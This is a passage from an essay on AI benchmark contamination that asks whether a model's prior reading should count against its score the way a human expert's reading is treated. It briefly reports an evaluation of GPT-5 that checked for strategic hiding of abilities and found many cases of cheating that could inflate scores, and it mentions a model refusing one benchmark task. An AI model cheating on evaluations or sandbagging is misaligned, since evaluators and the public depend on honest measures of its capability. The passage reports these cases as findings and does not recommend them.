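Mathematics has clearer cases, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct and whether an earlier one exists. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, catalogues on a website. The site lists a problem as open when Bloom does not know of a solution, though a journal may already have published one.

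In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. The problem concerns infinite lists of conditions such as "leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3". Suppose that for some infinite list of divisors, almost every whole number meets at least one condition, whichever remainders one chooses. The question is whether some finite part of the list must be enough to cover all but a tiny fraction of numbers, again for any choice of remainders. The model proved that it must. The mathematician Terence Tao checked the argument and initially regarded it as one of the clearest cases of AI solving an open problem.

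Another user of the site then noticed that the answer followed in a few lines from two old theorems. C. A. Rogers had proved that a finite list of conditions catches the fewest numbers when every remainder is zero. In a 1936 paper, Harold Davenport and Erdős himself had proved that, when every remainder is zero, the share of numbers caught by longer and longer parts of an infinite list approaches the share caught by the whole list.

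A patent examiner would recognise this situation, since both parts had been public for decades and combining them looks easy once someone has pointed it out. Yet Erdős, who knew one theorem as well as anyone could, had posed the question as open. GPT-5.2 Pro also took a different route, so it was not simply repeating the older argument. It deserves credit for a correct proof, and perhaps for a new one, but less for settling a question that the literature had almost answered.

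Tao's public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems records this distinction. It separates solutions with no known precedent from those for which someone later found an earlier solution, and it lists AI literature searches separately. An entry can move from one group to another when someone finds an old paper.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind ran its model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported progress on 13, of which five had solutions that seemed to be new and eight already had solutions in the literature. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data and nobody recognises it.

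### How much people borrow

Most human researchers would get very little credit under a standard that gave none for using published ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun shows this in unusual detail. For each of the 77 records set by March 2026, METR classified the main idea as imported if the contributor took it directly from a paper or software library, adapted if they changed it substantially, and invented if it originated in the speedrun.

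| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | Switching to a faster published library for attention, a core part of the model | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Using a pattern of connections from U-Net, an image-processing network, in a language model | 3.0 times |
| Invented | Muon, a new method for updating the model's weights | 1.6 times |

The product of the speedups is roughly the 31-fold total. Because the gains multiply, we can compare them on a logarithmic scale, where imported ideas account for about 55% of the progress, adapted ideas for 32% and invented ideas for 14%.

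METR also graded each record as shallow (such as adjusting a setting), moderate, deep, or a breakthrough that other researchers widely adopted. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper changes contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention soon after its release.

These figures understate the value of invention because they leave out Muon's effect outside the speedrun, which could be far greater than its effect on the record. Developers of large commercial models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it. Invention also became more common during the contest. Muon was the only invented idea among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were invented. People seem to have started with the literature and invented more once they had used it up.

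Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, and none was invented. This is weak evidence that AI systems are less inventive than people, because if a third of recent records are invented, four chosen at random would include no invented ones about a fifth of the time. An imported or shallow contribution can still take skill. One of the AI systems found a bug that human contributors had missed for months, which made the software silently ignore one of its settings.

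#### People and models on the same tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn made a more direct comparison in TasteVal, where people and models worked on the same problems. They sorted the solutions into four classes. A tuned solution follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings. A composed solution combines published components without really changing them. A modified solution changes the structure of at least one component, and an invented solution has at least one structural component not found in the literature.

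Of the human solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed, 8% were modified and none were invented. None of the 540 model solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, were invented either. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs, including failed experiments, and found no inventions.

The classes tracked success to some extent. Runs that used computing time much less efficiently than the best human expert mostly produced tuned solutions, while more efficient runs mostly produced composed ones. No model released before GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than one modified solution in 30. The human share of modified solutions, 8%, is not much more reliable, because there were only 24 human experts and it probably represents about two solutions.

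A language model, Claude Fable 5.0, sorted the solutions, with web access and up to 100 steps to search the literature for each one. A search that thorough will find a precedent for nearly anything, which may be why it found no inventions while METR, using a looser definition, found many in the speedrun. The tasks also gave people much less time than the speedrun's contributors had. Still, the same strict standard applied to the experts and the models, and neither met it. A tester who disqualified every solution built from published parts would also disqualify at least 92% of the human solutions.

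The offline agents in Prime Intellect's August 2026 speedrun experiment also relied on familiar techniques, such as limiting how far the weights can move in one update, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect was surprised by how little was new and could not tell whether this was a real limit of the models or a result of the contest.

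But some of the combinations were not easy to predict. When Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone and found some that helped together. Retesting one idea late in its run saved 31 training steps. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients for part of the training method that were almost perfect in theory, but they made the result slightly worse in practice. Under the reasoning in *KSR*, a combination of known ingredients counts for less when skilled people could have predicted its effect, and much of the work in these runs was finding out what the combinations would do.

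### What a benchmark should credit

Under these norms, an agent deserves credit for applying a published method well, as a person would. Choosing the right method among hundreds, getting it to run and noticing when it has stopped helping are all part of research. But neither an agent nor a person deserves credit for inventing a method that was already public, even if they had not read about it.

The same rule can produce different verdicts for a person and an AI agent. Someone who came up with a new training trick in a 2019 Kaggle competition made a contribution. An agent that uses the trick in the same competition today has not, even if it gets the same score, because the trick has since become public. A person who entered today would be treated the same way, so testers can justify the different verdicts without holding machines to a special standard.

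The duty to name sources is harder to apply to AI agents, because neither models nor people can reliably trace where an idea came from. Patent offices and journals don't rely on memory alone, since somebody searches the literature once the work is finished. A tester could likewise let an agent search after it submits its solution and ask it to list the closest earlier work. The eight Erdős problems that already had solutions suggest that such a search would often find earlier work.

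## Whether AI systems should face a stricter rule than people

Patent examiners and journal referees judge work against the public record, whoever produced it. Many people want benchmark testers to do something different, and to hold prior reading against a model when they would count it in a person's favour. The same-rule argument against this is short:

1. A fair comparison applies one rule to both sides.
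2. When a person does well on a research task because of what she has read, testers treat the reading as part of her expertise.
3. So testers should treat a model's reading as part of its expertise too.

Much of the support for this argument comes from philosophers and psychologists who compare human minds with other kinds of mind. Both of its premises need some revision, though, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

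### A flattering picture of people

Scientists who study animals have learned to distrust comparisons in which only one side gets scrutiny. In some experiments, a child sat in a familiar carer's lap while a chimpanzee faced strangers from behind plexiglass, and sceptics overlooked how much the setting helped the child. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means judging non-humans against an exaggerated picture of human ability.

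One complaint Buckner challenges is that neural networks need too much training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go from more than 160,000 human games and over 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated in 2016, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that critics undercount what people learn from. Human vision takes in roughly ten images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant about 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He would count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of training examples, rather than the one that common sense suggests. He argues that critics cannot fairly hold heavy training against machines until someone has worked out how much exposure people need.

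Research benchmarks can easily undercount human exposure in the same way. They record a human baseliner's result as eight hours of work and leave out the years of lectures and papers behind it. But Buckner wrote about perception and games, and deliberately left language aside. Counting human exposure properly also doesn't make it equal to a model's.

Few people sit a bar exam without practising on old questions, but some critics of AI benchmarks assume that people come to a test without such preparation. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, contrast a model that has in effect seen the exam with a human's "first-time performance". They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and for 13.8% they found both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They estimate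 that this exposure adds about four percentage points to models' accuracy, and say that removing the affected science and engineering questions would substantially narrow the gap with human experts. They don't estimate how much practice helped the people. They also didn't measure the effect on models, but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of affected questions and by an assumed factor of 0.4.

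In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is what a test records, from competence, the capacity behind it. Their examples are a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject and an anxious student who fails despite knowing it. Psychologists use the distinction to interpret both successes and failures in people, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models use it almost entirely to discount successes.

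One of their examples is a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in heavily nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the comparison had ignored the instructions, training and feedback that the people received and the models did not. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

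Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption that a model's solution can't be genuine if people would reach it differently. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, but a model that only looks up memorised sums can't, because it has no method to apply to a new sum. A sensible limit on the same-rule position is therefore to count prior reading, for people and models alike, only if it left behind a general method rather than just a stored answer.

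*RPC-Bench* also treats partial exposure to a paper the same way for models and people. It adds that newer models should do steadily better if memorisation explained the scores, and that GPT-5.2 did worse overall than its predecessor. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a newer model can differ from an older one in many ways besides being trained on more text.

People and machines are judged differently in games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair. Two concern preparation: whether both sides have practised equally, including at related games, and whether both have had access to the same knowledge compiled by others. Canaan and colleagues observe that such advantages usually count as skill when both players are people. A machine that knows more about the game than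 its human opponent may instead look unfair.

Before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, its programmers prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him, though none of the lines they prepared specially for him came up. Kasparov thought he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. He was asking for the same rule to apply to both sides, since he wanted the kind of preparation that Deep Blue's team had.

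### Equal rules and equal conditions

The premise that a fair comparison applies one rule can mean that both sides face identical conditions, or that testers use one standard for both when deciding what should affect the score. The difference matters because identical conditions sometimes favour one side.

Psychologists who study how animals learn from rewards give rats water and adults money. Paying both in dollars would treat them identically but make the experiment useless. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone uses cases like this to argue for "species-fair" comparisons. These sometimes involve placing human limits on a machine or a machine's limits on people, and sometimes giving each a different task that draws on the same capacity.

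One of Firestone's cases shows how giving people and machines identical test materials can mislead. Ullman and colleagues tested people and image-recognition programs on small patches of photographs. People recognised the object almost every time until the patch shrank past a certain size, and then hardly ever, while the programs got worse gradually. This seemed to reveal a basic difference between human and machine vision, but the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop in recognition.

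A research benchmark can go wrong in a similar way. If both must work from memory, with no web access, a person would draw on a few thousand half-remembered articles and a model on traces of millions. Telling both to ignore the published method would work no better. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a driver looking out for pedestrians can't separate what she knows about them from the rest of her knowledge, whereas a program trained only to detect pedestrians has nothing else to draw on. A large language model is more like the driver, since it can't reliably set aside part of its training on request.

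Complete equality between people and programs is out of reach. Canaan and colleagues argue that if a person may use every aid the program has, she could simply play the moves a copy of the program recommends, and the program would be playing itself. If testers instead forbid every technique that looks like mere calculation, nothing a program does could count. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history, could compete on completely equal terms.

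They also offer a more practical standard. People tend to call a contest unfair when one side gains substantially from "circumstances that should not affect the game". Physical strength, for example, should affect a weightlifting contest but not a chess game. By this standard, the first premise is hard to reject, because it only requires testers to use the same criteria for people and models when deciding what should count. It leaves open whether prior reading should count.

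### Answer keys, related papers and published methods

Nobody defends the use of an answer key. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two hypothetical students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having the answers beforehand. It argues that prior access is contamination only when it lets the test-taker reach the score by some route other than the ability the tester claims to measure. This criterion was written for AI systems but applies equally to people, and exam boards already cancel people's scores for item preknowledge. Holding AI systems to the same rule as people therefore does not excuse a model that has memorised test labels. At the other extreme, hardly anyone wants to mark a model down for knowing how to train a neural network.

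The dispute is therefore about related work (level 2) and the published method for the task (level 3). Angulo and colleagues describe two kinds of contamination that a secret test set does not prevent. In derivative contamination, the questions are new but the documents they are based on are public. A private benchmark built on published case reports has this problem from the start. In temporal contamination, the model's training data extends past the date of the discovery the model has to predict.

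A task taken from a published *Nature* article can have both problems. By Angulo and colleagues' own standard, though, whether an agent can fairly use a method it learned from the article depends on what testers claim. Knowing the method is part of the ability being tested if they claim that the agent can apply known methods to cell images, but it bypasses that ability if they claim that the agent can devise such methods. Both conclusions would also hold for a student who had learned the method from the article.

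*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) treats a model as contaminated if it has been exposed to "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer", which can include discussions and fragments of solutions. By that definition, a radiologist who recognises a rare tumour because she once read a case report is contaminated too. Applying the definition only to models would require a reason, and the most promising one is that reading may prepare people for new problems better than it prepares models.

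### Does reading prepare models as well as it prepares people?

Employers value a well-read researcher largely because she is likely to do better on problems nobody has written about yet. The second premise therefore depends on how well reading predicts future work. If it predicted less for a model than for a person, the model's reading would deserve less credit.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might be so. An exam covers only a few of the questions that someone who understands a concept should be able to answer. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

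In the formal version, an interpretation f of a concept labels each possible example x as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which this is true:

for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept. A model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, so it could answer the same questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages.

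The study tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example and 40% at editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing.

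These figures come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail like this. A model can also reproduce a definition from a textbook, whereas an agent in PaperBench or MLE-bench has to produce code that runs. The argument assumes that any person who can define a haiku clearly can also recognise and write one, which is the sort of assumption about people that Buckner thinks researchers should check. People can also fail to use what they have just read, as Gick and Holyoak found with the tumour problem.

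Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives another reason for doubt, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model may be able to answer a question it never trained on by piecing an answer together from similar questions. This approach might fail on a problem unlike anything in print. But experts also piece answers together from similar cases, as they did in most of the human solutions in TasteVal.

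Psychologists have a name for the property in dispute. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that, without checking for this, nobody can interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's. A simple version of the statistical model is

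x = ν + λη + ε

Here x is the score, η is the underlying ability, λ is how much the score rises with ability, ν is the starting level and ε is noise. Prior reading could change either ν or λ. Suppose that for people ν is 10 and λ is 1, so a person with an ability of 40 scores 50 on average. If reading raises a model's ν by 20 points, to 30, the model scores 50 on average with an ability of 20. Subtracting 20 points from every model's score would correct this.

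But suppose the reading also halves λ, so that ability affects the score half as much, because any model that knows the method does fairly well. A model with an ability of 20 then scores 40, while a person with the same ability scores 30. At an ability of 60, the model scores 60 and the person scores 70. The test overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so no fixed discount can correct both errors.

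The paper's example is a personality test, where the score means nothing apart from the trait it is meant to measure. Research benchmarks differ because whether code works doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a score is informative about that task even if it is a poor guide to general ability.

Recent results are mixed on how well models' abilities carry over to new kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Prior reading may not be the reason for this gap, because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, and this is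 much harder to do for tasks that require judgement.

A model from Google DeepMind produced solutions to five Erdős problems that seemed to be new, and an agent without web access got most of the way to the human record in the NanoGPT speedrun. These results suggest that models can apply their reading to new problems, but whether they do so as well as people is still an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to measure how much worse people and models each do on unfamiliar tasks.

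### Reasons to treat models differently

Even if reading prepared people and models equally well, there could be other reasons for a stricter rule, the most obvious being that models have read much more. The usual reply is that wide reading is part of a deployed system's capability. Canaan and colleagues make a similar point about games, where access to more information than any person could process may seem unfair, although it would be very desirable in practical work. Someone could still lower scores for all prior exposure, as François Chollet's formula for intelligence as learning efficiency does, but an employer who only wants the work done has no reason to.

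The reply is convincing for general knowledge and related work. A model working on a new problem can still draw on related papers in its training data, so testers have no reason to remove those papers' effect from its score. It won't have a paper that solves the problem, because nobody will have written one. The reply therefore applies to knowledge of the published method only where the job itself consists of problems with published solutions, as much routine engineering does.

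A rule that discounted target papers for everyone would lower models' scores much more than people's. Suppose that a benchmark has 90 tasks, and that knowing the target paper adds 20 points to the score on a task. A baseliner who has read three of the papers gains 60 points in total, or two-thirds of a point per task. A model that has learned from all 90 gains 20 points per task. Removing the effect from both scores would lower the model's average by 30 times as much as the baseliner's. So people who worry about how much models have read can get most of what they want without a special rule for AI.

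#### Developers who choose the training data

Reddy M and Karmakar say that one cause of contamination is developers deliberately adding benchmark questions to the training data. Less blatantly, a developer may add a lot of practice material that resembles the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may outscore another because it has had more exposure to the task, not because it is better.

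People also choose what to study, and some pay for coaching. But a baseliner presumably hears about a task shortly before attempting it and has at most a bonus at stake. A developer may know for years which public benchmarks customers will look at, and could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the results. These differences are a good reason to demand better evidence from developers about what went into the training data, but once testers have that evidence, they don't justify disallowing reading that testers would allow a person.

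#### One memory in every copy

If ten baseliners attempt a task, perhaps two have read the target paper, and their average reflects the mixture. If ten copies of a model attempt it, either all of them trained on the paper or none did. Running the model more often therefore doesn't average out the effect of its reading. Suppose that differences in prior reading typically shift scores on a task by 10 points, and that luck on the day shifts them by another 10. The standard error of an average over n attempts is then

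n different people: √((10² + 10²) / n)

n runs of one model: √(10² + 10² / n)

With 30 attempts, this comes to 2.6 points for the people and 10.2 for the model.

A defender of the same-rule position can reply that shared memory is a real advantage, since a company that runs a thousand copies gets a thousand well-read workers. That is true, but the statistical problem remains. Testers should treat 30 runs as the work of one reader, just as they would if one person could attempt the task 30 times and forget each attempt.

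#### Forecasts about unpublished research

The best argument for a stricter rule comes from forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that if AI agents automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. That speedup would depend on discoveries that are not in any training set. If AI systems score well partly because they know the target papers, forecasters will expect the speedup too early. This concern applies more to benchmarks made from publications than to METR's own tasks, which are mostly private.

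Testers need not apply a stricter rule to models than to people, since a human score that depends on having read the target paper is an equally poor guide to performance on unsolved problems. If testers discount only the model's score, they will make the model look too weak whenever the human baseliners had also read the paper.

Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to contamination than comparisons between models and people. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found uneven contamination that could distort a ranking in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, though its method tends to miss contamination in reasoning models. If every model gains 10 points from contamination, the ranking of the models stays the same, but each model moves up 10 points relative to the human score.

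*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that testers can rarely rule out contamination, which weakens any inference from a score to an ability. It cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. But uncertainty about whether exposure happened isn't evidence that it affected the score. Exposure made a large difference in the speedrun experiment with hints and no detectable difference in MLE-bench, so discounting all AI scores would be a guess. Testers can't rule out exposure among human baseliners either.

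### When a high score is a warning

In safety testing, underestimating a model may be worse than overestimating it, though the arguments for a stricter rule mostly assume the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Newsroom America reports a possible twofold speedup. If testers dismissed signs of such an ability as the product of the model's wide reading, developers and governments could be unprepared for its effects.

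A model that can break into a computer system using a published method is as dangerous to the system's owner as one that invented the method. This suggests a more lenient rule, under which a model gets credit for whatever it can do, regardless of how it learned.

The case for this rule depends on the costs of two errors. Let p be the probability that a high score reflects an ability that the model could really use. If testers ignore the score and the ability is real, the cost is M. If they act on the score and the ability is not real, the cost is A. Acting is the better choice when

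p × M > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + M)

If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, testers should act on any score that has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. If they were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Evaluators already take underestimates seriously. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically hiding its abilities. The review also found many cases of the model cheating, which could have inflated its scores.

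Angulo and colleagues point out that researchers who study contamination and those who study elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) seldom cite each other. When coders applied their checklist to documents from developers and researchers, only 13% of the documents reported how much effort or computing power had gone into elicitation. The figure is rough because the coders often disagreed. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or of the test.

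The laxer rule shouldn't cover everything. Memorised test labels are no cause for alarm because they are useless outside the test, although memorised code for a working cyberattack is dangerous in itself. Some dangers, such as a runaway acceleration of AI research, would require methods that nobody has published, so a score that relies on target papers is weaker evidence of those dangers than of an attack by known methods. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to stop responding to them.

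How strict the rule should be depends on what testers conclude from a score, as well as on the stakes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using conference submissions whose reviews are public. The models judged too many unsound proposals to be sound. Any model that had memorised the reviewers' verdicts should have done better, so possible exposure makes the finding of failure more convincing. Testers should give a model every advantage before claiming that it can't do a task, and remove any advantage it won't have in practice before claiming that it can, a policy that would make sense for people too.

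### Two researchers and a forgotten source

Suppose Ines and Tom are equally able researchers attempting a task whose published solution the testers have withheld. Tom read the paper last week and scores 70. Ines has not read it and scores 50. Under the same-rule position, testers may keep or adjust Tom's 70, as long as they would do the same for a model that had trained on the paper. Under the stricter-rule position, Tom keeps his 70 but the model loses the benefit of the paper. Under the laxer rule, if the task were dangerous, Tom's 70 and the model's full score would both stand as measures of what they could do now.

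The example is awkward for the stricter-rule position, but it also undermines the second premise of the same-rule argument. Ines and Tom are equally able and would do equally well on a task from a paper neither had read, so his extra 20 points can't reflect expertise that helps with new problems. Testers can tolerate this advantage in people for the same reason that examiners tolerate a student happening to revise the right topic, but that reason doesn't apply to a model that has trained on every target paper. If Tom had read the paper because he reads everything in his field, that habit would help him on other tasks too, but then he and Ines would not be equally able.

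An expert might solve a task with a method she heard in a talk years ago, having forgotten the talk and believing that she thought of the method herself. She understands the method and can use it on other problems, so it is part of her expertise, although she deserves no credit for inventing it. Under the same-rule position, a model in her situation gets the same treatment. A defender of the stricter rule might credit the expert with an original idea and the model with only recall, reasoning that the model had almost certainly encountered the method before and the expert probably had not. A safety tester who applied the laxer rule would not care where either of them got the method.

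A single rule can reach a stricter verdict on the model than on a human expert because the evidence about them differs. Suppose that knowing the method raises anyone's chance of solving the task from 30% to 60%. If 5% of experts have come across the method, an expert's success raises the probability that she is one of them to only about 10%. If the probability for the model was 90% beforehand, its success raises that to about 95%. The same reasoning therefore gives the benefit of the doubt to the expert but not to the model. The courts' old presumption that inventors know the prior art fits the model better than it fits any person.

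Both cases depend on the second premise. Most defenders of a stricter rule can accept the first premise if "one rule" means one standard for what ought to count. They disagree with the same-rule position about whether a model's reading predicts the performance that the score should predict. Related work plausibly helps both people and models with new problems, so the same-rule position is stronger there unless someone shows that models benefit less. The published method doesn't help anyone, whether Tom or a model, with a problem that has no published method. Justifying a special rule for AI systems would require comparing people and models with similar exposure to related work, and showing that the models' scores fall further on tasks that are new to both.

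## Ways to equalise prior reading or correct for it

A tester can equalise prior reading by briefing the people or by looking for people and tasks for which neither side has read the relevant work. Alternatively, the tester can record what both the people and the models have been exposed to and adjust the scores. These methods differ greatly in cost and don't all measure the same thing.

### Briefing the people

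To strengthen their human baselines, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their 24 experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before seeing the task. The experts knew only the outline of the problem. One sample task, which was left out of the benchmark, is to choose training text in nine languages for a small language model. Under this protocol, an expert would be able to read about choosing training data in general, but not yet look for tricks suited to those nine languages or to the scoring rule.

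In sixteen hours, an expert could read 32 articles at half an hour each, which is about six weeks of reading for an average American academic. This is a tiny fraction of what a model trains on, but each task draws on only a small part of the literature, and the experts already had research experience directly related to their tasks. A few dozen well-chosen articles might therefore close much of the gap in relevant reading.

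During the attempt, the experts and the models described experiments to the same coding agent instead of writing code themselves. The agent ran the experiments on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. Unlike PaperBench's baseliners, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how efficiently the two sides used their computing time:

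compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Both times are for reaching the same score, the final score of whichever side did worse. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Measured against the best human attempt at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because the benchmark has only eight tasks and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of them.

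The final scores were much closer. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 on a scale where the best expert scores 1. Prior reading could help explain why the model's lead was larger on efficiency, since a researcher who already knows which recipe works doesn't need to use computing time to find it. But better experimental design would produce the same pattern.

The protocol can't show how much the briefing helped, because every expert received it. Reading about a field also doesn't prepare anyone for an unfamiliar test format. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or too detailed, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten hours of computing time than in their first ten. Rejections used no computing time, but the fall suggests that the experts were still learning how the set-up worked. Practice on a spare task would be a sensible addition to the reading.

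Models may benefit from a briefing too. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep generating text between experiments instead of waiting, and it searched the literature much more widely. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. Any gain could also have come from the extra thinking rather than the wider search.

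The main cost of this approach is paying the experts for their time. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. At that salary, the reading costs about $480 to $1,900 per person, so a tester who can afford expert attempts can probably afford to brief the experts too.

### Choosing people and tasks without exposure

For *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead recruited people who knew nothing about the projects behind the test cases. The 248 cases come from 26 research projects that AI agents ran for weeks or months under the supervision of senior researchers. Each case is a point at which a senior researcher corrected an agent's plan. The test-taker sees the project's files as they stood before the correction and chooses between the agent's plan and the corrected one.

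In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The corrected plan kept the small model and fixed the scoring program, which had failed to extract the model's answers from its output.

Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs answered 182 of the 248 cases correctly, or 73.4%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 63.5% at the most favourable of several settings. Guessing would give 50%. The participants could ask an AI assistant to explain the files. The default assistant ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored only 29% in the main test, so it probably didn't supply many of the right answers, but it may have saved the participants a lot of reading. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers had varied, so the scores don't show how people and models compare on research decisions in general.

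The 13 people had no prior exposure to the projects because they had never worked on them, and the models had none because the project files were not yet public. If Sun and colleagues had built their cases from well-known papers, they could still have found people who had not read those papers, but the models would probably have trained on them. Recruiting people who have not read a paper removes exposure only on the human side, so if the model has already trained on that paper, the comparison is less equal than it would be with people who had read it.

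Screening people for exposure can also change who takes part. Specialists who have never read a landmark paper in their own field may be less able than their colleagues or work on something slightly different. A pilot for *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) compared 29 people, screened to exclude previous experience of language-research tasks, with 67 people from an earlier, unscreened group. The screened group did better when the instructions were helpful and much worse when they were misleading. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people without exposure may approach a test differently from other people.

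#### What new tasks leave open

A new task has no published method or answer, so it rules out exposure at levels 3 and 4 for both sides, but not general knowledge (level 1) or related work (level 2). Even on Jaffe and Sherburn's new tasks, most of the human solutions combined published components. With the faulty scoring program, it helps to know that a long run of zeros often means a broken test, which a person or a model could have learned from somebody else's account of a similar mistake. A new task therefore can't show whether a model did well because it reasons well or because it had read more related work than the human baseliners.

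New tasks also take a long time to write and don't stay new. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of theirs took about 30 hours to design and build. They withhold the tasks to protect them, which prevents outsiders from checking how new they are. Sun and colleagues have published all 248 questions with the reference answers, so anyone can examine them, but later models may train on them.

When tasks must come from published papers, testers can exclude those that a model can recall. *Priced Guidance* (2026), which tests whether models can generate future research ideas, gave models only a paper's title and asked for its problem, method and findings. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with a summary of the paper. The study dropped any paper on which any tested model scored 80 or more, and used 87 of the remaining papers as its test set. This filter removes the clearest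 cases of recall, but a model that scored 70 may still recall much of the method. The remaining papers will also tend to be obscure.

#### A model that has not read the papers

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on data that excludes the test material. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and models two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract and asked them to pick the one with the real results. The experts were right 63.4% of the time, and the models averaged 81.4%. To check whether the models had been trained on the abstracts, the researchers also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. This model also beat the human experts.

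So a model could beat the experts without training on the test abstracts, although it may have needed to train on the rest of the neuroscience literature. Choosing between two abstracts is also a much narrower task than doing research. To run the same check on a leading commercial model, its developer would have to repeat an extremely expensive training run for one benchmark.

### Chollet's formula for prior knowledge

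If a tester can't remove exposure, the remaining option is to measure it and take it into account. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it then needed. He defined the system's prior knowledge of a task, which he calls its priors, as

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol)

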